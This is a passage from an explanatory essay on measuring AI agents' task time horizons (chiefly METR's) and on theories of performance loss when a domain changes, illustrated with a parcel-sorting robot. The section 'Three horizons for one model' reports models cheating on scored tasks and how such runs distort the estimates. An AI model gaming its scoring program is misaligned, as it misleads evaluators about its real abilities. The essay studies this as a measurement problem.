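In January 2026, METR revised its task suite and re-estimated 14 models. The first four rows below come from that revision.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
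| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. According to a METR note from the same month, the correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The first four rows predate it.

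The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide because the suite contains few tasks that the model fails, and finding where a curve crosses 50% requires tasks on both sides of the crossing. METR's David Rein insists in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that "extremely noisy" is meant literally. The January revision expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had successfully timed people on only five of these 31 and used estimates for the rest. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that all measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

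The horizon values also depend on which tasks are in the suite. METR's revision of the suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, mainly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell by about a fifth, from 165 to 131 days, though METR also measured a somewhat smaller set of models.

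In a further METR update published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluate public models on skills relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they are the most recent.

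### Three horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. Presumably, METR got the shortest by counting these runs as failures, the middle one by leaving them out and the longest by counting them as successes. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

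A small example shows how the scoring of a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which three are honest successes, three are honest failures and four involve cheating. With a slope of 0.6, the success rate at 16 hours translates into these horizons:

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate at 16 hours | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
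| Count as failure | 30% | 6 hours |
| Leave out | 50% | 16 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | 43 hours |

The curve is shallow, so changing the success rate by 20 percentage points changes the horizon by a factor of nearly three. The longest of the three horizons is also longer than any task in the example, just as 71 and 270 hours are beyond the range in which METR trusts its suite.

None of the treatments is neutral. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the scoring program, which may be much easier than doing the work. Leaving the runs out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheats are no harder for it than other tasks of the same length. Krsteski and Meyer note that agents may exploit shortcuts when they work near the edge of their competence, and in that case leaving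 the runs out removes many of the hardest tasks for the model and makes the horizon too long. (A model that cheats may also be pursuing a different aim from the tester's, which is a separate problem.)

### The same ten minutes in different domains

All of these horizons come from software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to existing benchmarks in other domains. Nobody had timed people on many of them, so METR took human times from whatever was available:

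| Domain | Benchmark | Source of the human times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software repair | SWE-bench Verified | Annotators' estimates for an engineer who knows the code |
| Competitive programming | LiveCodeBench | One researcher's typical times for easy, medium and hard practice problems |
| School mathematics contests | MATH | The same researcher's times on 28 problems |
| Harder mathematics contests | Mock AIME | The exam's three hours, divided among its 15 questions |
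| Science questions | GPQA Diamond | The average of two experts' times |
| Computer use | OSWorld | The length of demonstrations |
| Driving | Tesla's driver assistance | Distance driven, at an assumed 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways |

People often fail too, and an average over only the successful attempts leaves those failures out. People succeeded on 72% of OSWorld tasks, so METR divided the times by 0.72. This gives the expected total working time if one person after another tries a task until somebody succeeds.

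Most of the benchmarks also have only an overall score for each model, which many combinations of horizon and slope could produce. METR assumed a slope of 0.6 in these cases and chose the horizon that reproduced the score. It warns that the errors can be large when a model's horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length.

In data up to about March 2025, the best models had time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling its horizon about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. These values are now old, and the pattern of exponential growth across domains is better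 supported than any single horizon.

Differences between domains make it hard to use one difficulty scale for all of them. Suppose a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use. With a slope of 0.6, it would succeed at 88% of ten-minute software tasks but only 20% of ten-minute computer-use tasks. If ten minutes of human work always represents the same difficulty, the whole gap comes from the model's poor preparation for computer use.

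Human working time also depends on how much practice people have had, and most have pointed and clicked for years. In a sample of 550 failures on OSWorld, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often after the agent had planned its steps correctly. People's short times on these tasks partly reflect practice that the model lacks, and this lack partly explains the model's low scores. Human time is therefore a consistent basis for judging how well prepared a model is compared with people, but not for judging how hard a domain is regardless of the agent. A fixed conversion rate between domains can't correct for the difference, because the rate changes whenever progress is faster in one domain than in another, as it has been in mathematics compared with driving.

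For the parcel robot, we could time skilled workers at both sites. If torn labels slow them down, the new site is harder by this measure. A polished floor that doesn't slow them down would add nothing to the measured difficulty, so we would attribute the robot's skidding to its lack of preparation. But the times would not reflect the lorries that leave early, because nobody could deliver those parcels and METR's usual method averages only successful attempts. Working time therefore can't replace an estimate of the attainable maximum.

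### When longer tasks are not harder

In some domains, task length hardly predicts success. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, far longer than any video in the test. METR considered a horizon meaningless here and excluded benchmarks on which most models had a slope below 0.25. With a slope that low, doubling the length changes the odds of success by a factor of less than 1.28.

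One possible explanation is that long videos contain a lot of irrelevant material. METR tested this on CG-Bench, whose 3,000 questions come with the length of the relevant passages. For the model GPT-4o-mini, each doubling of that length lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require more steps than one about a short video. In the terms used earlier, the goal depth would be the same. A video's length also differs from the time a person needs to answer, because someone with a video player can skip to the relevant part. This is evidence against video length as a measure of difficulty, but human working time might still have done better.

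Price is also a poor measure of difficulty for machines. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, how often OpenAI's o1 succeeded was not significantly related to what the jobs paid. This surprised METR because the work resembles its own tasks.

Even in METR's own suite, the time a task takes humans is only part of its difficulty for models. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's original horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone determined difficulty, the model would have had roughly even odds on every task in this range, and six attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

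### Human time and fitted difficulty

The agreement between human time and difficulty for models can be tested directly. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, fitted item response theory to models' results on several benchmarks, including METR's original 170 tasks. Their version gives each task a second number, its discrimination $a_t$, so that

$$P(\text{success})=\sigma\big(a_t(\theta-b_t)\big)$$

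where $\theta$ is the model's ability and $b_t$ the task's difficulty. A task with high discrimination separates strong models from weak ones sharply, while a task with $a_t=0$ says nothing about ability.

The fit makes no use of human times. Liu and colleagues then compared the difficulties with the human times for METR's tasks and found an approximately straight line:

$$\log(\text{human time})=\text{slope}\times b_t+\text{intercept}$$

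The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human work. So human time is a good guide to which of METR's tasks are hard for models, over a range from one second to 16 hours. This wide range improves the fit, because a one-second task is easier than a one-day task on almost any measure. The line could therefore fit well overall even if human time and difficulty were only weakly related among tasks of about two hours.

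Liu and colleagues also use the line to estimate, from models' results alone, how long humans would take on tasks that nobody has timed, in benchmarks of software repair, machine-learning competitions, office work and cybersecurity. They report that the estimates agree well with the human annotations available for software repair and cybersecurity. They exclude cybersecurity tasks that no model solved, because the fitted difficulty of those tasks is unreliable. They also apply the line to model abilities and find a 50% horizon that doubles about every six months. They consider this independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because they use METR's human times to convert to minutes.

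For an unfamiliar domain, inferring human time from model results would hide the models' lack of preparation, which is what we want to detect. The earlier model, with a horizon of 100 minutes in software and 2 minutes in computer use, succeeds half of the time on a two-minute computer task, so the task's fitted difficulty equals the model's ability. A line calibrated on software would convert this difficulty into 100 minutes of human work. The estimate would be 50 times too long, or nearly five units of difficulty too high, because the model's poor preparation makes the task look harder. In such a domain we still need to time people. The gap between the measured time and the estimate from model results would then show how unprepared the models are, provided that the scoring works and enough models have attempted the tasks.

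### People with and without context

How long a person takes on a task also depends on what they already know. METR's contractors have the right skills but have never seen the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, Naam estimates that specialists in the field would take as little as a tenth of the time.

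Suppose an insider needs 12 minutes for a job that takes a new hire two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon on METR's scale would have a 12-minute horizon on the insider's scale. If insiders were ten times faster at everything, every horizon would shrink by the same factor and the doubling time would stay the same. If their advantage grew with the length of the task, horizons on their scale would also grow more slowly.

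The human times for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who knows the code, whereas those in METR's suite assume someone who doesn't. An hour on one benchmark is therefore not the same amount of work as an hour on the other, even though both concern software.

Witkin also objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. The same reasoning applies here. If the sample were uniformly too slow or too fast, this would distort the horizons but not their growth. Only an error that varies with task length would distort both.

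### Messy work

METR's original paper found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks. It also listed systematic differences, quoted by Witkin, between its tasks and real work: all of its tasks can be scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. METR later found that agents performed substantially worse when their work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ in ways that affect a model's performance much more than a person's.

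METR's November update tests this measure with tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The same generation of models reportedly completes week-long tasks with checkable answers.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks autonomously, grouped by the estimated human time:

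| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success falls with length here too, but the kind of work also matters. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The figures don't control for length, so differences in length may explain some of this spread.

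A METR-style curve drawn through the October figures, with each group placed at the middle of its range, crosses 50% at about 2.2 hours. The figure reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks is a working week, nearly 20 times longer, although OpenAI's agents may have used other models. Part of the difference is probably because OpenAI's researchers know their own code and so work faster than people without that context would.

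Naam estimates that the horizon for real tasks at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He compares these with benchmark horizons 33 and 41 times longer, which he extrapolated from a general capability index rather than measured. If specialists really are ten times faster than METR's contractors, context could explain a factor of ten in the gap, leaving a factor of three or four for messier work and errors in the estimates. His OpenAI figure also includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The adjustment tries to allow for a maximum attainable success rate below 100%, which human time alone doesn't capture.

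Naam concludes that progress on real tasks is much slower than the benchmark trend, but that conclusion depends on the success rate he chose. The same rough curves through OpenAI's figures put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. Both 80% values lie far below the shortest tasks in the table, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor. If they are roughly right, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks over those seven months while still failing many short ones.

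## How can the loss of performance in a new domain be modelled?

A difficulty estimate describes a task, whether it comes from programs, other agents' results or people's working time. To predict how much performance an agent will lose in a new domain, we also need a model of how that domain relates to the old one. Theorists have built several such models, each for a different kind of change. Some give only an upper bound, which can be much larger than the actual loss. Others give the loss itself but require information about the new domain that is rarely available beforehand.

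### When the inputs change

The best-known model concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories and whose decisions have no further consequences. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained in one domain, the source, will do well in another, the target, for which few or no labelled examples exist. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of rules the classifier could have learned, and let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be the shares of source and target inputs that rule $h$ gets wrong. Leaving aside the extra uncertainty from finite samples, the bound is

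$$e_T(h)\le e_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

- The source error $e_S(h)$ comes from labelled examples in the old domain.
- The distance $d_{\mathcal H}(S,T)$ comes from comparing pairs of rules in $\mathcal H$. For each pair, we count how often the two rules disagree in each domain. Half the distance is the largest difference between the two counts, as shares of all inputs. This requires no labels, because two rules can disagree whether or not we know which one is right.
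- The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest total of source error and target error that any single rule in $\mathcal H$ achieves.

The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the best single rule for both domains. In the target domain, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal H}$ higher in the target domain than in the source domain. In the source domain, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The errors of $h^*$ in the source and target domains add up to $\lambda$.

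Suppose the parcel robot has to send long and very long parcels to a separate bay, and the only rules it can learn are cut-offs, such as "everything over 80 centimetres". The two sites receive different parcels:

| Length | Old site | New site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 40% | 10% |
| Medium | 30% | 20% |
| Long | 20% | 30% |
| Very long | 10% | 40% |

Two cut-offs disagree only about the parcels between them. The share of parcels in such a range differs most between the sites for long and very long parcels together, which make up 30% of parcels at the old site and 70% at the new one, so half the distance is 0.40. The robot's learned cut-off is too high and separates only the very long parcels, so its error at the old site is 0.20. The correct cut-off is the same at both sites, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is therefore 0.60, but the robot's actual error at the new site is 0.30, the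 share of long parcels there.

Now suppose medium parcels must also go in the separate bay at the new site. The parcels arriving are the same as before, so the first two terms don't change, but the robot now misplaces medium and long parcels, giving an error of 0.50. No cut-off suits both sites. The best compromise makes no errors at the old site and misplaces 20% of parcels at the new one, so $\lambda=0.20$ and the bound is 0.80. Watching unsorted parcels arrive wouldn't reveal the difference, so we need labels from the new site. With a hundred labels, we can measure the robot's error there directly, to within about ten percentage points. Ben-David and colleagues also studied how best to combine a few target labels with plentiful source data in training.

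If the labelling rule stays the same, we can estimate the new error rather than only bound it. Mohri's *Advanced Machine Learning* calls this case sample bias correction. If every kind of parcel at the new site also occurs at the old one, we can weight each old result by how many times as common that kind of parcel is at the new site. Long parcels are 1.5 times as common there, so the predicted error is 1.5 × 0.20 = 0.30, which is correct. But if medium parcels had to be separated at the new site, the method would still predict 0.30 and be wrong by 20 points. The estimate is also unreliable when it depends on inputs that were rare at the old site. If only one parcel in a thousand had been very long there, each of those few results would count 400 times.

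Developers can also try to shrink the distance by hiding from the classifier whatever differs between the domains. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues called a good representation of the inputs intuitively crucial. But hiding too much can raise $\lambda$. If the robot can't measure length, the two sites look identical to it and the distance is zero. It then has to send either every parcel or no parcel to the separate bay, and each rule's errors at the two sites add up to 1. So $\lambda$ rises to 1, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

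### When the consequences of actions change

A classifier's mistake on one parcel doesn't affect the next parcel. An agent that acts over many steps creates its own later situations, so a small change in what its actions do can grow. Take two environments with the same starting state, observations and actions. Suppose that for every state and action, the distributions over next states differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, so that no event's probability changes by more than $\varepsilon$. If a policy stays fixed for $H$ steps, its success probability changes by at most

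$$|J_{\text{new}}(\pi)-J_{\text{old}}(\pi)|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

To see why, we can run the policy in both environments side by side. While the two runs are in the same state, we can match up their chance events so that they move to the same next state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. They therefore pass through the same states for all $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$, and one run can succeed where the other fails only if their states have differed at some step.

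| Steps | Largest change, ε = 0.001 | Largest change, ε = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 200 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.86 | almost 1 |

A policy that was optimal in the old environment has a regret of at most twice this amount in the new one. The factor of two arises because the shift can both lower the old policy's score and raise another policy's score. Suppose a robot can repair a machine or fetch help, each option works half the time, and the robot chooses repair. If the chances at a new site are 0.4 for repair and 0.6 for help, each has changed by only 0.1, but the robot's regret is 0.2. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the limit on regret passes 1 at 69 steps and is no longer informative, since regret cannot exceed 1 anyway.

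Actual losses can be much smaller than these limits. In the rusty plant described earlier, each of ten operations became 0.10 less likely to work, so the success rate could have changed by up to 0.65. It fell by 0.40, and the robot's regret was only 0.10.

The limit is exact when every slip makes the task fail. If each of 200 moves always worked before and now has a 0.01 probability of ruining the task, success falls from 100% to 13%. An agent that can recover from slips might lose almost nothing under the same $\varepsilon$. The formula also doesn't distinguish between a harder environment and a policy poorly suited to it. If no policy can avoid the slips, the agent's regret is zero, but if walking more slowly would prevent them all, the regret is 0.87.

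The formula is related to the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). They compared a real environment with an agent's model of it, estimated from experience. If the estimated probabilities and rewards are accurate enough, a policy earns nearly the same return in both over a limited number of steps, so the agent can rely on plans it makes in the model. An agent that enters a new domain and doesn't adapt is in a similar position, except that its model is out of date rather than imprecise.

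The exact form depends on how the agent is scored. If only success at the end counts, the change is at most about $\varepsilon H$. For 20 steps at $\varepsilon=0.01$, this approximation gives 0.20 instead of 0.18. If the agent can earn up to one point at every step, an early divergence can lose it points at every later step, and the total can change by about $\varepsilon H^2/2$. Yamin and colleagues make a similar assumption in their theory of memory, that small errors in predicting the next state cause only small errors in judging the value of actions.

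### When a cause changes

The number $\varepsilon$ records how much the outcomes have changed but not why. Often one thing has changed and the rest follows from it, and an agent that knows the causes can work out what follows. A causal model describes the environment as a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable's probabilities depend only on its direct causes, $\text{pa}_i$:

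$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \text{pa}_i)$$

An intervention replaces one of these factors and leaves the others alone.

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has received a certain treatment. In a version with invented numbers, half of the patients on the old ward have an infection, and 90% of infected patients and 10% of the others have damaged skin. The doctor loses 4 points for missing an infection and 1 for a false alarm, so it is better to flag any patient whose risk is above 20%. The doctor flags those with damaged skin, with an average loss of 0.25 points per patient. On the new ward, a preventive cream has kept everyone's skin intact.

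Two explanations fit the old ward's records equally well. Either the infection damages the skin, or damaged skin lets the infection in.

| True explanation | Cost of the doctor's rule on the new ward | Lowest possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infection damages the skin | 2.00 | 0.50, by flagging everyone |
| Damaged skin lets infection in | 0.40 | 0.40, by flagging no one |

If the infection comes first, half of the patients on the new ward still have it and the doctor misses every one. If the damage comes first, the cream has cut infections to 10% and the old rule is still the best one. Both explanations imply the same frequencies on the old ward, so no amount of data from there could show which is true. But if we know the causes and what changed, we can calculate both the doctor's new score and the best achievable one. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent can also use an approximate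 causal model to find policies whose regret grows only in proportion to the model's errors, as long as these are small.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that act repeatedly and see only part of the state. The method evaluates how a given policy would perform under a specified shift. If the shift is unknown, the agent maintains a joint estimate of the current state and domain and uses it to plan.

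The main theorem of Richens and Everitt goes in the opposite direction, from low regret to a causal model. A local shift changes a variable's value in a way that doesn't depend on the other variables, for example by fixing it, adding a constant or swapping yes and no. If an agent keeps its regret below $\delta$ under every local shift and every random mixture of such shifts, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences its score. For small $\delta$, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$, and if the agent is always optimal, the reconstruction is exact. The theorem holds for almost all tasks in which the best policy depends on the environment. One exception occurs when a variable changes only the spread of the outcomes and never their average, because no optimal choice depends on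 it.

*Summary of Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model* explains why this is plausible. An agent that keeps its score high whatever disturbs the environment must account for the factors that directly influence the score, the factors that influence those, and so on.

In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a workshop paper from May 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan give a small example of inferring a causal link from an agent's choices. The agent earns a point for correctly guessing a hidden variable $A$, which is 0 or 1. When the tester fixes another variable $B$ at 0, the agent guesses 0. The tester then mixes this setting with one that forces $A$ to be 1, and lowers the share $q$ of the original setting until the agent changes its guess, at $q=5/7$. Both guesses are equally good at that point, so $\tfrac57\,P(A=0\mid B=0)=\tfrac12$, which gives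 a probability of 0.7 that $A$ is 0. With $B$ fixed at 1, the same procedure gives 0.1. Since forcing $B$ to a different value changes this probability, $B$ must be one of the causes of $A$.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that determine its score, which is true of a doctor sorting patients but not of a robot carrying parcels. It also assumes that the scoring rule stays fixed and only the environment changes, whereas the world-model theorem described earlier assumes the reverse. The agent is told which shift has happened, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because coping with an unknown shift is harder and must require at least as much knowledge. Some shifts, such as new kinds of variable or a biased selection of cases, are not naturally described as interventions. The regret condition is also extremely demanding, since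 it covers local shifts in every variable. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove it.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove the restriction against decisions that affect the environment. One example in the workshop version is a sprinkler that earns points for wet grass and loses some for using water. Whether the grass is wet depends on the sprinkler and on the rain, which depends on the month. The workshop version instead assumes that the tester already knows the direct effects of the agent's decision (for agents that act repeatedly, only those within the same time step) and that the agent is optimal under every shift. They left agents with small regret to later work.

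The theorem implies that an agent will do badly under some local shift if its behaviour doesn't contain an accurate causal model. We can't determine from the theorem whether the agent's new domain is that shift, or how much performance the agent would lose there.

### Difficulty relative to experience

The old ward left the doctor without a fact that the new ward required. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) turns this kind of gap into a measure of difficulty. His generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that training leaves unexplained:

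$$GD=\frac{K(\text{new solution}\mid\text{training solution})}{K(\text{new solution})}$$

The denominator is the length in bits of the shortest program that performs well enough in the new situations. The numerator is the number of bits still needed to produce that program from the shortest program that is optimal in training. Suppose the shortest acceptable program for the parcel robot's new site has 1,000 bits. If it differs from the old site's program only in the braking distance, 20 bits may be enough to specify the change, and the difficulty is 0.02. If 300 of the bits are a routine for reading torn labels, which the old site never required, the difficulty is 0.30. A long solution therefore counts as easy if training already supplies most of it, unlike under the measures based on the task alone.

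No general procedure can compute this measure, as with other measures based on shortest programs. It also assumes that training has produced the simplest optimal program, while a real robot may have learned a longer one that fails in the new situations for reasons specific to that program.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, count rules instead of program lengths. Many rules fit any set of training data, and only some of them also work on the test. A learner needs an inductive bias, meaning anything that makes it favour some rules over others that fit the data equally well. The amount of inductive bias a task requires is

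$$\tilde I=-\log_2 P(\text{rule works on the test}\mid\text{rule fits the training data})$$

where the probability is over rules drawn at random from a very broad set. Suppose the new site has ten kinds of parcel that the robot has never seen, and each kind belongs in one of two bays. There are 1,024 ways to assign them, all of which fit the old site's data perfectly. Only one is completely right, so the task requires 10 bits. If we accept one misplaced kind, 11 assignments are good enough and the requirement drops to about 6.5 bits.

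We can't calculate the fall in the score from these bits alone. An agent that chose at random among the fitting assignments would get everything right once in 1,024 tries, but real agents don't choose at random. The robot may already know that fragile parcels usually go together, which could supply most of the ten bits. So $\tilde I$ measures how much information an agent needs to have already, and we need a separate test to find out whether a given agent has it.

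Boopathy and colleagues also prove an upper limit on $\tilde I$, under some smoothness conditions. Let $W$ be the Wasserstein distance between the training and test inputs, which is the smallest average distance the training inputs would have to move to become the test inputs. A rule is guaranteed to work on the test if it lies within a certain radius of the true rule. This radius is proportional to $1/W$, so doubling $W$ halves it. If the fitting rules have ten free parameters, halving the radius can divide the share of fitting rules within that radius by $2^{10}$, which adds ten bits to the limit.

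In the experiments, tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state required much more inductive bias than fully visible ones. Learning to classify simple images from a few examples required more than classifying complex photographs with plenty of training data. But the practical estimate for classification assumes that the training examples are a random sample from the test distribution, so the classification results measure how hard it is to generalise from a limited sample within one domain. They don't test how well the definition works when the domain changes, although it covers that case.

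### Can we measure the distance between domains without an agent?

Total variation and Wasserstein distance can be calculated from the two domains alone, but they count differences that may not matter. Suppose a self-driving car trained on streets where all the other cars are blue is moved to streets where they are all red. No image from the new streets could have come from the old ones, so the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Yet almost everything a driver needs to know about blue cars is also true of red ones. Arbital's *Distances between cognitive domains*, an undated encyclopedia entry, uses blue and red cars to argue that the distance between domains depends on the class of algorithms that reason about them.

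The distance in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues depends on the set of rules in this way. Suppose the four parcel lengths are equally common at one site, and another site receives only short and long parcels, in equal numbers. Half the distance is 0.25 for a robot that can learn only cut-offs and 0.50 for one that can treat each length separately, because the second robot could have learned a rule that depends on the particular mix of lengths.

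Yamin and colleagues compare domains using a list of goals instead of an agent. Two domains are equivalent if, for every goal on the list, the same actions are near-optimal in every state. A street with red cars and a street with blue cars are equivalent for driving across town but not for counting blue cars. This definition doesn't depend on how an agent is built, but it only classifies domains as equivalent or not, without measuring how far apart they are. It also assumes that the agent can identify the state, so an agent whose camera doesn't register red paint properly will fail in a domain that counts as equivalent.

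Arbital's definition treats two domains as separate if an agent could learn to reason well about at least one of them without knowing about the other. Moving between them can therefore be much harder in one direction than in the other. A child can learn arithmetic without algebra but would struggle to learn algebra without arithmetic. For less obvious pairs, such as designing cars and proving theorems, the entry treats the distance as dependent on one's theory. People who think one general ability accounts for most of the skill in both will call them close, while people who give more weight to chess programs that can't play Go will call them far apart.

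Outsiders often don't know what a language model's old domain was. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) points out that developers train these models in several stages on different data, much of which they don't disclose. A programming request in an odd format may resemble text from the first stage but nothing in the later stage that teaches the model to follow instructions. The model then has the knowledge it needs but fails to do what it was asked. A single measure of distance from all the training data would not show this difference between stages.

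Tools can also shorten the effective distance between a task and the agent's training data, even though neither has changed. A model can't answer a question about yesterday's news from what it learned in training, but it may answer easily with a search engine.

Some measures of the distance between domains don't depend on the agent. However, an agent can lose no performance across a large distance, yet lose a lot across a small one if the change affects something it does poorly.

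### What the 2026 transfer theorems limit

When only the mix of tasks changes, total variation does limit how much an agent's average score can change. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and two mixes differ by $\eta$ in total variation, the average scores can't differ by more than $\eta$. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, shows how an agent can reach this limit. If the agent fails at some task, there is a new mix within $\eta$ of the old one in which that task has a share of at least $\eta$. For example, if the parcel robot sorts everything except tubes, and tubes make up 5% of parcels at the new site but none at the old one, its average score falls by 0.05.

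Majumdar concludes from this that arbitrarily small shifts can stop an agent from counting as generally competent. The theorem behind this conclusion is weaker, because it requires $\eta$ to be larger than the failure rate that the definition of competence allows. Suppose the definition allows failure on 10% of tasks and the agent fails on 5%. A shift of 0.05 or less then cannot raise the agent's failure rate above 10%. Small shifts can disqualify only agents whose failure rate is already near the limit.

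The paper also contains a theorem on bounded transfer, which the abstract presents as ruling out unlimited generalisation across families of tasks. An agent trains on $n$ tasks drawn from a distribution $D$. The theorem compares its average score on those tasks with its expected score on new tasks from $D$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\text{expected score}-\text{score on the training tasks}]\,\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2I}{n}}$$

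Here $I$ is the mutual information between the training tasks and the resulting agent, which measures how much we could learn about the training tasks by examining the agent. With $I=50$ (in natural units) and 10,000 training tasks, the average gap is at most 0.10. The new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the theorem limits only how inaccurate a measured score can be for the domain in which we measured it. An agent with no such gap could still fail every task in a different domain.

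### Limits and predictions

The models need different information and answer different questions.

| Model | What we have to know | What we get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain-adaptation bound | Inputs from both domains, and a value or assumption for λ | A limit on the new error |
| Reweighting of old results | That the labelling rule is the same and all new kinds of input occurred before | A prediction of the new error |
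| Step-error bound | The largest change in the outcome of any action | A limit on the change in success and on regret |
| Causal model | The causes, and which of them has changed | A prediction of the new score and of the best achievable one |
| Generalisation difficulty, inductive-bias measure | The solutions or rules that training leaves open | The information an agent lacks, but no score |

Only a known causal model predicts both the fall in performance and how much of it is avoidable. It also requires the most prior knowledge, because the modeller must already know the causes and the shift between domains. Someone who knows both has little need to observe the agent's failure to predict the loss.

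The limits are more useful after performance has dropped, because we can use them to calculate how large a change would be needed to explain the drop. The parcel robot's success rate dropped by 0.31. Suppose each parcel takes 20 moves and the polished floor is the only suspected cause. A floor that changes the outcome of each move by at most $\varepsilon$ can explain the drop only if $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{20}\ge 0.31$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least 0.018. If the engineers test the floor and find no change above 0.005, the floor can explain a drop of less than 0.10, and they should look at the labels and the lorries.

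## Which number should describe the decline?

The parcel robot sorts 80% of parcels at its training site and 49% at the new one. The simplest measure of its decline is the raw drop, 31 percentage points. A manager can use that number directly to plan how many people she needs to sort parcels by hand. It describes the robot less well, because no robot could have sorted some of the parcels it failed to sort.

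The relative decline allows for this by comparing each score with the attainable maximum. The robot reaches 0.80 of a possible 0.95 at the training site, or 84%, and 0.49 of a possible 0.70 at the new site, or 70%. The new score is also 61% of the old one, and the failure rate has more than doubled, from 20% to 51%. Both a "39% decline" and a "14-point decline" can describe this robot, so readers need to know what a percentage is a percentage of to interpret it.

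### Dividing the robot's loss

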